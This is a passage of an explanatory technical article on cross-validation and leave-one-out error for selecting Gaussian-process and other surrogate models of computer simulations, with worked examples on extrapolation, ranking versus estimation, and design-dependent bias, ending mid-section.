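# Cross-validation and held-out error for choosing surrogate models that must extrapolate

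## Surrogates, held-out error and what it means to extrapolate

A surrogate model, which some authors call an emulator, is a fast statistical model that engineers fit to the results of a slow computer simulation (the simulator) and then use in its place. Ranftl, Rolf and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* that a single simulator run in biomechanics can take hours, days or weeks, and that a reliable estimate of the uncertainty in the output typically needs thousands to millions of runs. Their approach is to run the simulator at a manageable number of inputs, fit a function to the results, and use that function instead.

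The recipe doesn't specify which function to fit. Engineers usually choose among several candidates by comparing how well each one predicts simulator runs held out of the fitting. This works well when they will use the surrogate at inputs much like the ones already simulated. It is much less clear that the comparison picks the right surrogate for conditions nobody has simulated, where designers often most need a prediction.

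### A rocket booster as an example

The textbook chapter *Four Motivating Datasets* describes data from NASA's simulations of a proposed reusable rocket booster that would glide back to Earth after delivering its payload. NASA simulated the booster's re-entry before building prototypes. The simulator, a fluid-dynamics code, took three inputs (speed as a Mach number, angle of attack and side-slip angle) and returned six outputs, including lift and drag. In the late 1990s, one run took between five and twenty hours. The training design is the set of inputs at which engineers run the simulator, and the first design for the booster was a hand-built grid of 3,167 runs. Those runs would have taken roughly two to seven years one after another, so NASA spread them over a supercomputer.

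The runs were spread unevenly over the inputs. Lift behaves in a complicated way near the speed of sound, especially at high angles of attack, so the engineers added batches of runs there and did fewer in the high-speed region, where lift is smoother. In a second campaign, with an improved version of the code, they used a statistical model to decide where to run next and did only 780 runs. A surrogate fitted to those 780 lift values then predicted lift on a dense grid of inputs.

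### How a Gaussian process predicts

The booster surrogate was a variant of the Gaussian process, which *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (Collins, Huerta and colleagues, 2026) describes as historically the dominant surrogate for expensive simulators. A Gaussian process assumes that nearby inputs give similar outputs and that the similarity fades with distance. In the simplest version in *Gaussian Process Regression*, a chapter of the same textbook, the correlation between the outputs at two inputs is $\exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2)$. This correlation is 1 at distance zero, about 0.37 at distance one, and about one in ten million at distance four.

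The prediction at a new input $x$ is a weighted sum of the outputs already simulated, and it comes with a variance:

$$\mu(x) = k(x)^\top K^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k(x)^\top K^{-1} k(x).$$

Here $y$ holds the simulated outputs minus their average, $k(x)$ holds the correlations between $x$ and each design point, and $K$ holds the correlations of the design points with one another. At a design point, the prediction equals the simulated output and the variance is zero. As $x$ moves away from the design points, every entry of $k(x)$ shrinks towards zero, and so does the subtracted term in the variance. The variance therefore rises towards its value before any data were included, and the prediction returns towards the overall average.

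Once the variance reaches that starting value, it stops growing, however far away $x$ goes. The variance formula does not contain $y$, so for given covariance settings the stated uncertainty depends on where the engineers ran the simulator, not on the outputs. In practice they estimate the settings from the outputs, so the outputs affect the uncertainty indirectly. The error bars widen because of the similarity assumption, and they can be too narrow if the booster's lift behaves in a new way at high speed.

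### Held-out error

The training runs are no use for measuring a surrogate's error, because a Gaussian process reproduces them exactly unless the modeller adds a noise term, as *An efficient methodology for modeling complex computer codes with Gaussian processes* (2008) notes. A good Gaussian process and a bad one therefore both have zero error on those runs. Held-out error is the error on labelled points that were not used to fit the surrogate.

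The simplest arrangement is a hold-out set: the engineer reserves some runs, fits on the rest and predicts the reserved ones. In K-fold cross-validation the engineer divides the runs into K groups, fits the surrogate K times, each time without one group, and averages the errors on the missing groups. Leave-one-out (LOO) validation takes this to the limit, with one run per group. For $m$ runs, *Inverse Uncertainty Quantification using the Modular Bayesian Approach based on Gaussian Process* (2018) gives the error as

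$$\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{LOO}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl[y(x_i) - \hat y_{-i}(x_i)\bigr]^2,$$

where $\hat y_{-i}$ is the surrogate fitted without run $i$. LOO needs no extra simulator runs, and for Gaussian processes closed-form formulas can replace the repeated fitting.

The square root of a mean squared error is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), in the units of the output. To compare across outputs, engineers often use the predictivity coefficient:

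$$Q^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}.$$

A $Q^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction. A value near 0 means the surrogate does little better than predicting the average of the test outputs everywhere, and a negative value means it does worse. A mean squared error of 4 gives $Q^2 = 0.96$ where the output variance is 100, but only 0.2 in a flat region where the variance is 5. When all candidates are tested on the same points, the output variance is the same for each, so $Q^2$ and RMSE always rank them in the same order.

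Both numbers are averages, so they depend on where the points lie. In *Model predictivity assessment*, Fekhari, Iooss and colleagues (2022) define an ideal $Q^2$ with a measure $\mu$ that sets how much accuracy matters in each region of the input space. Where the inputs have a known distribution, they suggest using that distribution as $\mu$. For a surrogate about to go into use, this is the deployment distribution. Test points chosen far from the training design tend to overstate the error under $\mu$, and they correct for this by weighting.

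The region where surrogates are tested can also change which one scores best. Collins and colleagues compared eight surrogates by 5-fold cross-validation on 500 simulated runs with twelve inputs. A full Gaussian process came first, both on RMSE and on a score for the whole predictive distribution. They then used the same surrogates to recover one unknown input from its output, and Bayesian projection pursuit regression came first on the distribution score for that output. They attribute this to the input lying in a region where every method was accurate, which favoured the methods with the narrowest intervals. This is hardly a general result, since it comes from a single randomly drawn input, but the ranking changed without any extrapolation.

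### Four situations that go by the name of extrapolation

People use "extrapolation" for at least four different situations, and held-out error runs into different trouble in each.

The simplest kind of extrapolation is to inputs outside the design's range, such as a booster flying faster than any simulated Mach number. *Four Motivating Datasets* describes another case, a laser experiment that drives shock waves down a gas-filled tube. All twenty laboratory runs used circular tubes, but the researchers would like predictions for oval ones. A common definition, which *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) takes from King and Zeng, counts a prediction as extrapolation if it falls outside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest region without dents that contains every point. By this definition, predicting at the highest simulated speed and the steepest simulated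 angle together is extrapolation unless some run combined the two, even though each value is within its own range. *Prediction of High-Performance Computing Input/Output Variability* (2020) tested surrogates on 585 predictions outside the hull. Surrogates fitted to the logarithm of the output tended to give nonsensically large errors there, because exponentiation magnifies errors.

*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) explains such failures generally: flexible models make almost no assumptions about the process behind the data, so their behaviour is arbitrary where data are missing. A guarantee about their error there needs an extra assumption. *Optimal Extrapolation Bounds for Sparse Fourier Sums* (2026) shows that for general model classes, a small error inside an interval implies nothing about the error outside it, but if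 the truth and the model are both sums of a few pure frequencies, the error inside the interval bounds the error just outside it.

Thin coverage is a milder problem. Suppose that engineers use the booster surrogate mostly at high speed, where the design has few runs. The LOO error weights every run equally, so the crowded region near the speed of sound dominates it, and a surrogate could win the comparison by predicting well in a region that hardly matters in use. This is covariate shift, which *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) defines as a change in the distribution of inputs while the relation between input and output stays the same. If the design has some probability of reaching every region used in deployment (a condition called overlap), one can in principle reweight the held-out errors by the density ratio, which is the deployment density divided by the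 training density. Reweighting cannot help beyond the design, because there are no held-out errors there.

Researchers also make the opposite mistake and treat interpolation as extrapolation. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024) examined tests meant to show models extrapolating to unfamiliar materials. Where the models did well, the test materials mostly lay inside the region the training data covered, so good scores on those tests are evidence about interpolation.

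In a conditional shift, the relation between input and output changes. The booster data contain an example, since NASA improved the solver between the two campaigns. A surrogate fitted to the old code may predict the new code badly at the same inputs, and held-out runs from the old code would not reveal the error. When the inputs shift as well, the two problems are hard to separate. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual definition of a changed relation breaks down where training and test inputs do not overlap, because there is no common input at which to compare the old relation with the new one.

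The last situation concerns outputs. A designer searching for a better material wants a value beyond anything in the data; Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns*, start from the observation that discovery requires property values outside the known distribution. Such a record need not involve unusual inputs. *TabularMath* (2026) built prediction tasks out of school mathematics problems, with the larger answers reserved for testing. With at most 128 training rows, 96.2% of the test answers exceeded every training answer, yet on average 82.3% of the test questions had every input within its training range. (That is the range of each input separately, so some of them may still lie outside the hull.)

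Some models cannot predict a value above the training maximum, whatever the inputs. In a toy problem in *High-Tc superconductor candidates proposed by machine learning* (2024), the truth was $y = 2x$ plus noise, and the test values were all higher than the training values. Ridge regression, a linear method, continued the upward trend, but kernel ridge regression and the tree-based method XGBoost never predicted a value above the training maximum. A held-out set drawn from the training range would not have exposed this failure.

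### Estimating an error and ranking by it

An engineer certifying a surrogate for a safety analysis needs held-out error to estimate how large the surrogate's error is, while one choosing among several surrogates needs it only to rank them correctly. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) treats estimation and selection as separate properties of cross-validation and describes selection as generally harder to analyse.

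Choosing the better of two models can be easier than estimating the error of either. In *Cross-Validation, Risk Estimation, and Model Selection*, Wager (2019) simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,600 noisy observations and fitted boosting and regression forests to each. The forests were clearly more accurate, but across the datasets the cross-validated errors of the two methods had nearly indistinguishable distributions. Within each dataset, the forests still consistently had the lower cross-validated error. Cross-validated error is the sum of the noise in the data, the model's excess error and a small cross-term. The noise is the largest part, but it is the same for both methods on a given dataset, so it cancels when one error is subtracted from the other.

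Wager's result assumes that the test inputs come from the training distribution, and a deterministic simulator has no noise to cancel. The logic still carries over. A criterion can be wrong by any amount and rank perfectly, provided that it is wrong by the same amount for every candidate. Take three invented surrogates and two invented criteria, with errors as a percentage of the output's range:

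| Surrogate | True error in deployment | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| B | 11 | 3 | 11 |
| C | 12 | 4 | 10 |

Criterion 1 is 8 points too low every time, so it is a bad estimate and unsafe to use for setting a safety margin. But it correctly ranks A first, B second and C third. Criterion 2 is never off by more than 2 points and has an average bias of zero, but it reverses that order.

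Rank correlation measures the agreement between two orderings. Spearman's coefficient, as *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines it, is the ordinary correlation computed on ranks instead of values. For $n$ candidates without ties, it equals $1 - 6\sum d_i^2/(n(n^2-1))$, where $d_i$ is the difference between candidate $i$'s two ranks. The coefficient is 1 for criterion 1 and −1 for criterion 2. Selection regret is the true performance of the best candidate minus the true performance of the candidate with the best score. It is zero for criterion 1 and 2 points for criterion 2, which selects C. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which studies how to choose among decision policies for healthcare, reports these two measures and leaves out mean squared error, because selection only requires scores that correlate well with true performance.

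Regret and rank correlation can lead to very different judgments of the same criterion. If a criterion orders a hundred candidates correctly except that it puts the worst one first, the rank correlation is still 0.94, but the regret is as large as possible. Conversely, reversing the order of three nearly equal surrogates adds almost no regret.

A benchmark by Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026), in *Decision-Aware Evaluation of Physics-Informed Surrogates*, shows that whether held-out error picks the best surrogate can depend on how the resulting designs are judged. They fitted three surrogates for each of five printable polymers to predict how lattices crush under impact, then used each surrogate to pick ten designs. For carbon-fibre-reinforced polyamide, the surrogate with the lowest held-out curve error picked only two feasible designs, while one with about 50% more error picked ten. They conclude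 that low curve error is often not enough to identify good designs. But the surrogate with the lowest curve error did better on regret, the extra mass of the lightest feasible design among the ten compared with the lightest available. For the same polymer, its regret was zero grams, compared with 6.89 grams for the surrogate with ten feasible picks. In the main comparison of single-material surrogates, no surrogate had lower regret than the one with the lowest curve error on any of the five polymers, although on one polymer none of the three found a feasible design. Regret is the more relevant measure for an engineer who can check all ten picks in the simulator, whereas feasibility matters more to one who will build from the list unchecked.

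### Reward models and proposal models

The same arrangement occurs in machine learning outside engineering. A reward model is trained on human or other preferences to score a language model's answers, replacing a slower or more expensive judge as a surrogate replaces a simulator. Developers can check its accuracy on held-out preferences, then use it on answers that a language model produces after being trained to score highly. A proposal model is a generative model that produces new designs, usually on request for a high score, and so replaces the search an engineer would otherwise run with a surrogate. The requested score can be far beyond the data. *Reward Transport* (2026) pushed a molecule generator to an average logP (a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water) of 14.4, when the training molecules reached about 5.5. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model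 Replace the Experiment?*, treat chemistry, materials science and machine learning as one problem because in all of them a model replaces a slower or more expensive evaluation, and optimisation leads to the places where the model is wrong. The parallel has limits, since people's preferences are noisier than a deterministic code and a proposal model outputs designs instead of predictions. In each case, though, the developer chooses among candidates by a score on existing data, then uses the winner somewhere else. The question is whether the candidate with the best held-out score is still the best one there, even when the score is badly wrong about the size of the error.

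## How surrogates of computer simulations are validated in practice

Cross-validation has been part of the statistical study of simulators almost from the start. Chen, Loeppky and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis Methods for Computer Experiments*, trace the field to four papers, including Sacks, Welch, Mitchell and Wynn (1989) and Currin, Mitchell, Morris and Ylvisaker (1991). The approach that grew out of them uses a Gaussian process to predict the output of a deterministic code.

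The prediction depends on the kernel (the function that gives the covariance between outputs at two inputs), whose parameters have to be set. Petit, Bect and colleagues (2021), in *Parameter selection in Gaussian process interpolation*, credit Currin's group with bringing the two most popular methods into the field: maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed outputs most probable, and LOO cross-validation. Currin's group regarded maximum likelihood as a special kind of cross-validation, and the most reliable kind they had tried. Jones, Schonlau and Welch (1998), in a well-known paper on optimising functions that are slow to evaluate, set the kernel parameters by maximum likelihood, then used LOO squared error to choose among possible transformations of the output.

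The 2026 review by Collins and colleagues describes a workflow that these earlier authors would have recognized. After fitting a surrogate, the engineer checks its accuracy by cross-validation or a similar method. If the accuracy is too low, the engineer changes the surrogate or runs more simulations.

### The leave-one-out shortcut

Refitting a Gaussian process for every omitted run is slow because each fit requires inverting a matrix, which takes time that grows with the cube of the number of runs. With $n$ runs and a fixed kernel, one inversion is enough to compute all $n$ leave-one-out residuals.

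To see why, suppose that the outputs $y$ have mean zero and covariance matrix $K$, and list run $i$ last. Then

$$K=\begin{pmatrix} K_{-i} & k\\ k^\top & \kappa\end{pmatrix},$$

where $K_{-i}$ holds the covariances among the other runs, $k$ those between run $i$ and the others, and $\kappa$ the prior variance at run $i$. A Gaussian process fitted without run $i$ predicts $\mu_{-i}=k^\top K_{-i}^{-1}y_{-i}$ there, with variance $\sigma^2_{-i}=\kappa-k^\top K_{-i}^{-1}k$. The standard rule for inverting a matrix in blocks gives the last row of $K^{-1}$ as

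$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2_{-i}}\bigl(-k^\top K_{-i}^{-1},\; 1\bigr).$$

The diagonal entry of that row is $1/\sigma^2_{-i}$. Multiplying the row by $y$ gives $(y_i-\mu_{-i})/\sigma^2_{-i}$. Dividing the second quantity by the first leaves the residual:

$$y_i-\mu_{-i}=\frac{[K^{-1}y]_i}{[K^{-1}]_{ii}},\qquad \sigma^2_{-i}=\frac{1}{[K^{-1}]_{ii}}.$$

Petit and colleagues use the same formulas after subtracting a constant mean from the outputs. They note that LOO scores computed this way take about as long to compute as the likelihood, so computing time is no reason to prefer either.

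Three runs are enough for an example. Place them at inputs 0, 1 and 2, with outputs 1, 2 and 3, a known mean of zero and a prior variance of 1. Let the correlation be 1/2 at distance one and 1/4 at distance two. Then

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&\tfrac12&\tfrac14\\ \tfrac12&1&\tfrac12\\ \tfrac14&\tfrac12&1\end{pmatrix},\quad K^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac43&-\tfrac23&0\\ -\tfrac23&\tfrac53&-\tfrac23\\ 0&-\tfrac23&\tfrac43\end{pmatrix},\quad K^{-1}y=\begin{pmatrix}0\\ \tfrac23\\ \tfrac83\end{pmatrix}.$$

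Dividing each entry of $K^{-1}y$ by the matching diagonal entry of $K^{-1}$ gives the leave-one-out residuals. The standardised residual is the residual divided by its predictive standard deviation.

| Input | Output | LOO prediction | Residual | Predictive variance | Standardised residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.75 | 2.31 |

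The sum of the squared residuals, which engineers call PRESS (prediction sum of squares), is 4.16, and 4 of that comes from the last run. When that run is left out, the surrogate must predict one step beyond its data. It predicts half of the neighbouring output, because its predictions fall back towards the mean, while the true output keeps rising. The first run also lies outside the range of the other two, but its residual is zero because its output happens to be exactly half of its neighbour's. LOO error therefore includes a little extrapolation, at the edge of the design and over roughly one gap between runs.

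The shortcut requires $K$ to stay the same whichever run is left out. An engineer who re-estimates the kernel parameters each time changes $K$ and must repeat the parameter search $n$ times. In *Cross-validation based adaptive sampling for Gaussian process models*, Mohammadi, Challenor and colleagues (2020) avoid this by keeping the parameters from the full fit. But the omitted output has already influenced those parameters, so the residual isn't entirely out of sample.

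In the example, suppose that the prior variance is unknown and the engineer estimates it by maximum likelihood. The estimate is 3.11 with all three runs and 2 without the last run. The predictions are the same either way, because the prior variance cancels out of them. But the last run's standardised residual is 1.31 with the first estimate and 1.63 with the second. Its surprising output inflated the first estimate, which made the residual smaller. Re-estimating the distance over which correlation fades would have changed the predictions as well. With hundreds of runs, a single run usually has much less influence on the parameters, so the shortcut is a reasonable approximation.

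### What engineers do with the residuals

The first use of LOO is to set the kernel parameters. Maximum likelihood and LOO are similar methods. The likelihood is a product of predictive densities in which each run is predicted from the runs before it, while the LOO version predicts each run from all the others. An engineer can also minimise the LOO squared error, but this doesn't determine the prior variance, which has no effect on the predictions, so a second rule is needed. A common one, which Petit and colleagues name after the statistician Noel Cressie, sets the variance so that the squared standardised residuals average 1. In the three-run example this gives a variance of 1.87, compared with 3.11 from maximum likelihood, and therefore narrower error bars around the same predictions.

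Standardised residuals can also be used to check the fitted surrogate. If the kernel suits the simulator, they should look like draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Gration and Wilkinson (2018), in *Dynamical modelling of dwarf-spheroidal galaxies using Gaussian-process emulation*, built a surrogate for the likelihood of a model of how stars move in small galaxies. They plot the ordered residuals against normal quantiles, look for a trend against the predicted values, and treat any residual above 3 as a sign that the surrogate predicts poorly in some part of the input space. When a surrogate fails, they transform the data or switch to another kernel. They tested this approach on synthetic data from a toy model with three parameters and recovered a reliable confidence region from fewer than 100 evaluations of the model.

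One weakness of such plots is that LOO residuals are correlated with one another. If the kernel is right, the correlation between the standardised residuals of runs $i$ and $j$ is $[K^{-1}]_{ij}/\sqrt{[K^{-1}]_{ii}[K^{-1}]_{jj}}$, which is −0.45 for the first two runs in the example. A normal plot ignores this. Bastos and O'Hagan (2009) faced the same difficulty with errors on a separate set of new simulator runs, which are also correlated. Their overall check is the Mahalanobis distance,

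$$D=(y^*-\mu^*)^\top V^{-1}(y^*-\mu^*),$$

where $y^*$ holds the new outputs, $\mu^*$ the predictions and $V$ the predictive covariance matrix. For $m$ new runs, $D$ should be around $m$. A much larger value means that the surrogate is overconfident, and a much smaller one that its error bars are too wide. They also transform the errors into uncorrelated ones, which makes it easier to see where a misfit comes from.

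All of these checks test whether a surrogate's stated uncertainty is right. They are not much use for ranking surrogates, because one that predicts badly will still pass if its error bars match the size of its errors.

To rank surrogates from different families, engineers compare their PRESS or its average. Viana, Haftka and Steffen (2009) recommended fitting a large and varied set of surrogates and choosing by PRESS. They found it good at ruling out inaccurate surrogates and, given enough runs, able to identify the best one. With too few runs, PRESS may not identify the best of several close candidates, but the second-best is then almost as accurate.

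Published comparisons of surrogates can help an engineer choose which candidates to try, but they can't replace a test on runs of the engineer's own simulator. In *All Emulators are Wrong, Many are Useful*, Rumsey, Gibson and colleagues (2025) compare 32 surrogates on 60 test functions and 40 real datasets, mostly with default settings. They warn against using the results to decide which surrogate is best, because they consider the search for one that fits all purposes misguided and because more tuning could drastically change any method's results. They also note that earlier comparisons reached different conclusions depending on the context.

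Cross-validation has a similar role when the simulator returns a curve or field instead of a single number. Engineers usually compress such outputs into a few principal components (the patterns that account for most of the variation) and fit a surrogate to the weight on each one. The later components tend to be noisy and hard to predict. Collins and colleagues suggest cross-validating the surrogate for each component to decide how many to keep, because including too many can make predictions worse.

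The last common use of cross-validation is deciding where to run the simulator next. A popular rule chooses the input with the largest predictive variance. Mohammadi and colleagues object that this rule ignores the outputs, and that the variance is large at the boundary, so the rule can place many runs there even if the interesting behaviour is in the middle. A large LOO error, by contrast, occurs where the surrogate depended heavily on one run and probably needs more runs nearby.

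One obstacle to using LOO error in this way is that it can be computed only at inputs already simulated. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore fit a second Gaussian process to the errors and choose the next input by a criterion that favours high predicted error and high uncertainty while avoiding clusters.

The other obstacle is that a residual can be small by luck. Their example is a steep S-shaped curve with one run exactly in the middle. A surrogate fitted without that run still predicts the right value there by symmetry, so the leave-one-out error is zero where the curve is steepest. To correct for this, they add the predictive variance to the squared residual, then divide by the standard deviation of the squared error so that runs at the ends of the range don't dominate.

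The division partly undoes the repair. If $z$ is the standardised residual, the score simplifies to $(1+z^2)/\sqrt{2+4z^2}$, which rises steadily as $z$ moves away from zero. The score therefore ranks the existing runs in the same order as the size of their standardised residuals, and a run whose residual happens to be zero still gets the lowest possible score, 0.71. The three runs in the example score 0.71, 0.72 and 1.31. New runs will reach the steep part of the curve only if neighbouring scores are high or the second Gaussian process is uncertain there.

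### How well it works inside the design region

Petit and colleagues ran a large test of how much the selection criterion matters. They used the Matérn kernel, a standard choice whose parameter $\nu$ describes how smooth the simulator's response is, from jagged at 1/2 to perfectly smooth at infinity. Many engineers fix $\nu$ in advance, and each fixed value defines a family of models.

The test covered 48 problems. Twelve came from four outputs of a simulator for an electronic filter with six inputs, and the rest came from standard test functions with one to eight inputs. Each problem had 10, 20 or 50 runs per input. The team compared seven criteria, including maximum likelihood, three LOO scores and a hybrid that sets most parameters by maximum likelihood but chooses $\nu$ by LOO squared error. They measured the resulting accuracy on about 10,000 other points from the same region.

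The results for one filter output with 60 runs show the pattern. They are mean squared errors on the test points, in units of 0.00001, averaged over 100 random designs. The output has a variance of 1.

| Smoothness $\nu$ | Parameters set by maximum likelihood | Parameters set by LOO squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2,560 | 2,780 |
| 3/2 | 7.41 | 8.95 |
| 5/2 | 1.66 | 2.30 |
| 7/2 | 1.95 | 3.14 |
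| Infinite | 4.87 | 7.47 |
| Chosen automatically | 1.69 | 3.37 |

Going from $\nu=1/2$ to $\nu=5/2$ reduces the error more than a thousandfold, while switching between the two criteria changes it by a factor of two at most. More widely, when $\nu$ was chosen automatically, the criteria other than kernel alignment, which did badly everywhere, usually gave errors within a factor of two of the best. On the problems where accuracy varied most, the choice of $\nu$ typically explained over 80% of the variation and the criterion almost none.

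The hybrid criterion uses LOO error to pick among model families, so it is the most relevant one for choosing between surrogates. Its average error on this output was 2.00, compared with 1.66 for the best fixed family. LOO selection therefore did very well, though the task was fairly easy. One family was about a thousand times worse than the others, so even a crude criterion would have rejected it, and confusing $\nu=5/2$ with $\nu=7/2$ barely changes the error. The practice has served engineers well, perhaps because candidates that are hard to tell apart inside the design region tend to be nearly equally good there.

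LOO squared error worked less well for setting parameters within a family. Maximum likelihood did better overall, surprisingly even on squared error, which LOO minimises directly. Petit and colleagues also tested the common claim that LOO copes better with a badly chosen kernel. LOO did somewhat better when $\nu$ was far too low, but the gain was small compared with the accuracy already lost by using the wrong $\nu$. When $\nu$ was too high, maximum likelihood was more robust. They recommend choosing $\nu$ by maximum likelihood, together with the other parameters.

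The gap is wider for uncertainty. On the same filter output with automatically chosen $\nu$, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 96.3% of the time under maximum likelihood, but only 82.4% of the time under LOO squared error. Both surrogates predict this output with a $Q^2$ above 0.9999, so an engineer who needs only predictions can use either, but one who needs a safety margin should be much more careful with the LOO surrogate.

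Chen and colleagues showed that swapping the columns of a small design can reverse which of two surrogates predicts better. They compared two Gaussian processes, one with a constant mean and one that adds a linear trend, on a standard test function with eight inputs. They fitted both to the same 27 runs and tested them on 10,000 new points. They divided each RMSE by the RMSE from simply predicting the mean of the training outputs, so 1 means no improvement. The model with the trend had the lower error, 0.080 against 0.141. After they swapped the columns of the design, which doesn't change its theoretical properties, the constant-mean model had the lower error, 0.073 against 0.465.

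This is strong evidence against choosing a surrogate because it won a published comparison on a single design. It is weaker evidence about LOO selection. The best surrogate for each design was identified with a large hold-out set, but an engineer with a slow simulator has only the 27 runs and would have to detect the reversal from their LOO errors.

The two studies seem to disagree. Chen and colleagues found that the design had surprisingly large effects, while Petit and colleagues found that the model family mattered more. Petit and colleagues attribute the difference to design size. Their smallest designs had ten runs per input, whereas 27 runs for eight inputs is fewer than four per input. With so few runs, the estimated kernel parameters can be far off, and a small change in the design can change them a lot. The evidence for LOO selection is therefore better at ten or more runs per input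 than at fewer.

The five-fold comparison in the 2026 review illustrates current practice. Collins and colleagues drew the inputs uniformly at random from a cube and added a little noise to the fifteen outputs. The full Gaussian process had the lowest RMSE in all five folds. A polynomial surrogate was about as accurate as the linear baseline, probably because it overfitted. For every surrogate except that baseline, the 95% prediction regions contained the truth less than 95% of the time. The full Gaussian process took a median of 459 seconds to fit per fold, while a faster approximation took about 5 seconds.

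Having the lowest error in all five folds is reassuring, but the five results aren't independent, since any two folds share most of their training runs. Conditions did favour cross-validation, because the held-out points came from the same uniform distribution as the rest. The cross-validated error is therefore a fair estimate of the error on further points from that cube.

The ranking changed in a second example, where Collins and colleagues used 5,499 runs of an eleven-input simulation of tin under extreme pressure. The full Gaussian process couldn't handle that many runs, and Bayesian projection pursuit regression, the runner-up in the first example, had the lowest error on both parts of the output. They stress that neither result generalises, and recommend a careful cross-validation study for each new dataset.

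### The conditions the practice was built for

These methods were developed for problems whose inputs lie in a bounded region, usually a box that the engineer rescales so that every input runs from 0 to 1. Predictions outside the box are out of scope. In the tests by Petit and by Chen, the test points fill the same box as the training design, so the good results are for interpolation and mild extrapolation near the edges. Even inside the box, Gration and Wilkinson expect poor accuracy within about one correlation length of the boundary, because there are data on only one side.

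The engineer also chooses the design, and usually spreads it as evenly as possible, often with a Latin hypercube, which divides each input's range into as many slices as there are runs and puts one run in each slice. An even spread leaves no large region untested, so an unweighted average of the LOO errors is a sensible summary if every part of the box matters equally. But removing a run from an evenly spread design leaves an unusually large gap, so LOO error can overstate the error of the full surrogate.

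In the classic setting, the simulator is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output and a leave-one-out residual reflects only the surrogate's error. The held-out runs must come from the code that the surrogate is meant to replace. In *When the implementation matters more than the algorithm* (2026), a surrogate was trained on a simplified version of a building-design problem. For one output, its $R^2$ was 0.981 in five-fold cross-validation and 0.977 on new points from the same version, but −0.152 against runs of the original building simulator.

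Finally, the engineer can usually run the simulator more times. Gration and Wilkinson suggest starting with about ten runs per input variable, a rule of thumb from Loeppky and colleagues, then validating the surrogate and adding runs where they are needed. This makes a wrong choice of surrogate much less serious, because the engineer can run the simulator at a few of the input settings that matter and see which candidate predicted the results correctly. NASA could do that for the booster at a higher Mach number with several hours of computing per run, whereas the researchers with twenty laser experiments in circular tubes would first have to make an oval tube.

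## Theory: what leave-one-out error estimates for a fixed design

The usual argument for cross-validation assumes that the runs are independent random draws from the deployment distribution. Predicting a removed run is then a fair test of how the surrogate will predict new ones, because both come from the same distribution. This assumption fails when engineers choose the inputs. Leave-one-out error then depends on how they arranged the runs as well as on how good the surrogate is, and it can be several times too high or too low even when the surrogate isn't extrapolating.

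### What cross-validation estimates when the points are random

Even with random points, cross-validation doesn't quite estimate what an engineer wants, which is the error of the model fitted to the data at hand. In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) prove that for least-squares regression on a truly linear relation with normal noise, cross-validation, including LOO, estimates that error less accurately than it estimates the average error of models fitted to many datasets of the same size.

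The model's true error depends only on its fitted coefficients, while its cross-validated error depends only on the residuals. For given inputs, least-squares coefficients and residuals are independent, so the two errors are independent too. If two laboratories measured outputs at the same inputs, each with fresh noise, each could estimate its own model's error from the other's cross-validated error with no loss of accuracy.

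Bates and colleagues also found that the usual confidence intervals around cross-validated error are too narrow, because each point is used for both training and testing. In a simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 features, intervals designed to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time.

These results are about estimating a model's error. Comparing two models can be easier, as Wager showed in simulations. The results also depend on noise, which a deterministic simulator doesn't have. For a simulator, the main problem is where the runs are located in the input space.

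### Holes and pairs

Suppose a simulator has one input and its output varies like a random walk as the input changes. The best prediction between two adjacent runs is then the straight line joining them. The expected squared error at a distance $a$ from one run and $b$ from the other is $ab/(a+b)$, in suitable units.

If the runs are evenly spaced at a distance $h$, removing one leaves a gap of $2h$ with the missing run in the middle, so the expected squared LOO error is $h/2$. The full surrogate predicts across gaps of only $h$, and its expected squared error, averaged over the whole region, is $h/6$. If we ignore the two end runs, LOO therefore overestimates the full surrogate's expected squared error by a factor of three.

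If the engineer instead places the runs at random with the same average spacing, the true error and the LOO error are both about $h/3$. Even spacing therefore halves the true error but raises the LOO error by 50%. An engineer who used LOO error to compare the two designs would wrongly choose the random one.

Pairs of runs have the opposite effect. Pronzato and Rendas (2025), in *Weighted Leave-One-Out Cross Validation*, study ten runs between 0 and 1. Five are at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and each has a partner slightly to its right. The random-walk formula gives the following expected squared errors for such designs, again ignoring the ends:

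| Distance to partner | LOO error | True error | LOO divided by true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (evenly spaced) | 0.050 | 0.017 | 3.0 |
| 0.03 | 0.026 | 0.025 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.3 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.032 | 0.2 |

When the two runs in each pair are very close, the surrogate predicts a removed run well from its partner, but this doesn't show how well it predicts in the wide gaps between pairs. Pronzato and Rendas also found, with a smoother random function, that LOO strongly underestimated the error for close pairs and overestimated it for the evenly spaced design.

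The size of the bias also depends on the function. If the output has constant curvature and the surrogate still joins neighbouring runs with straight lines, the mean squared LOO error on an even design is 30 times the true mean squared error. The error at the middle of a gap grows with the square of the gap's width, so removing a run, which doubles the gap, multiplies the squared error there by 16. The rest of the difference arises because the removed run is always in the middle of its gap, where the error is largest.

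### Weighting the residuals

Pronzato and Rendas keep the LOO residuals but replace the plain average with a weighted sum. Their target is the integrated squared error,

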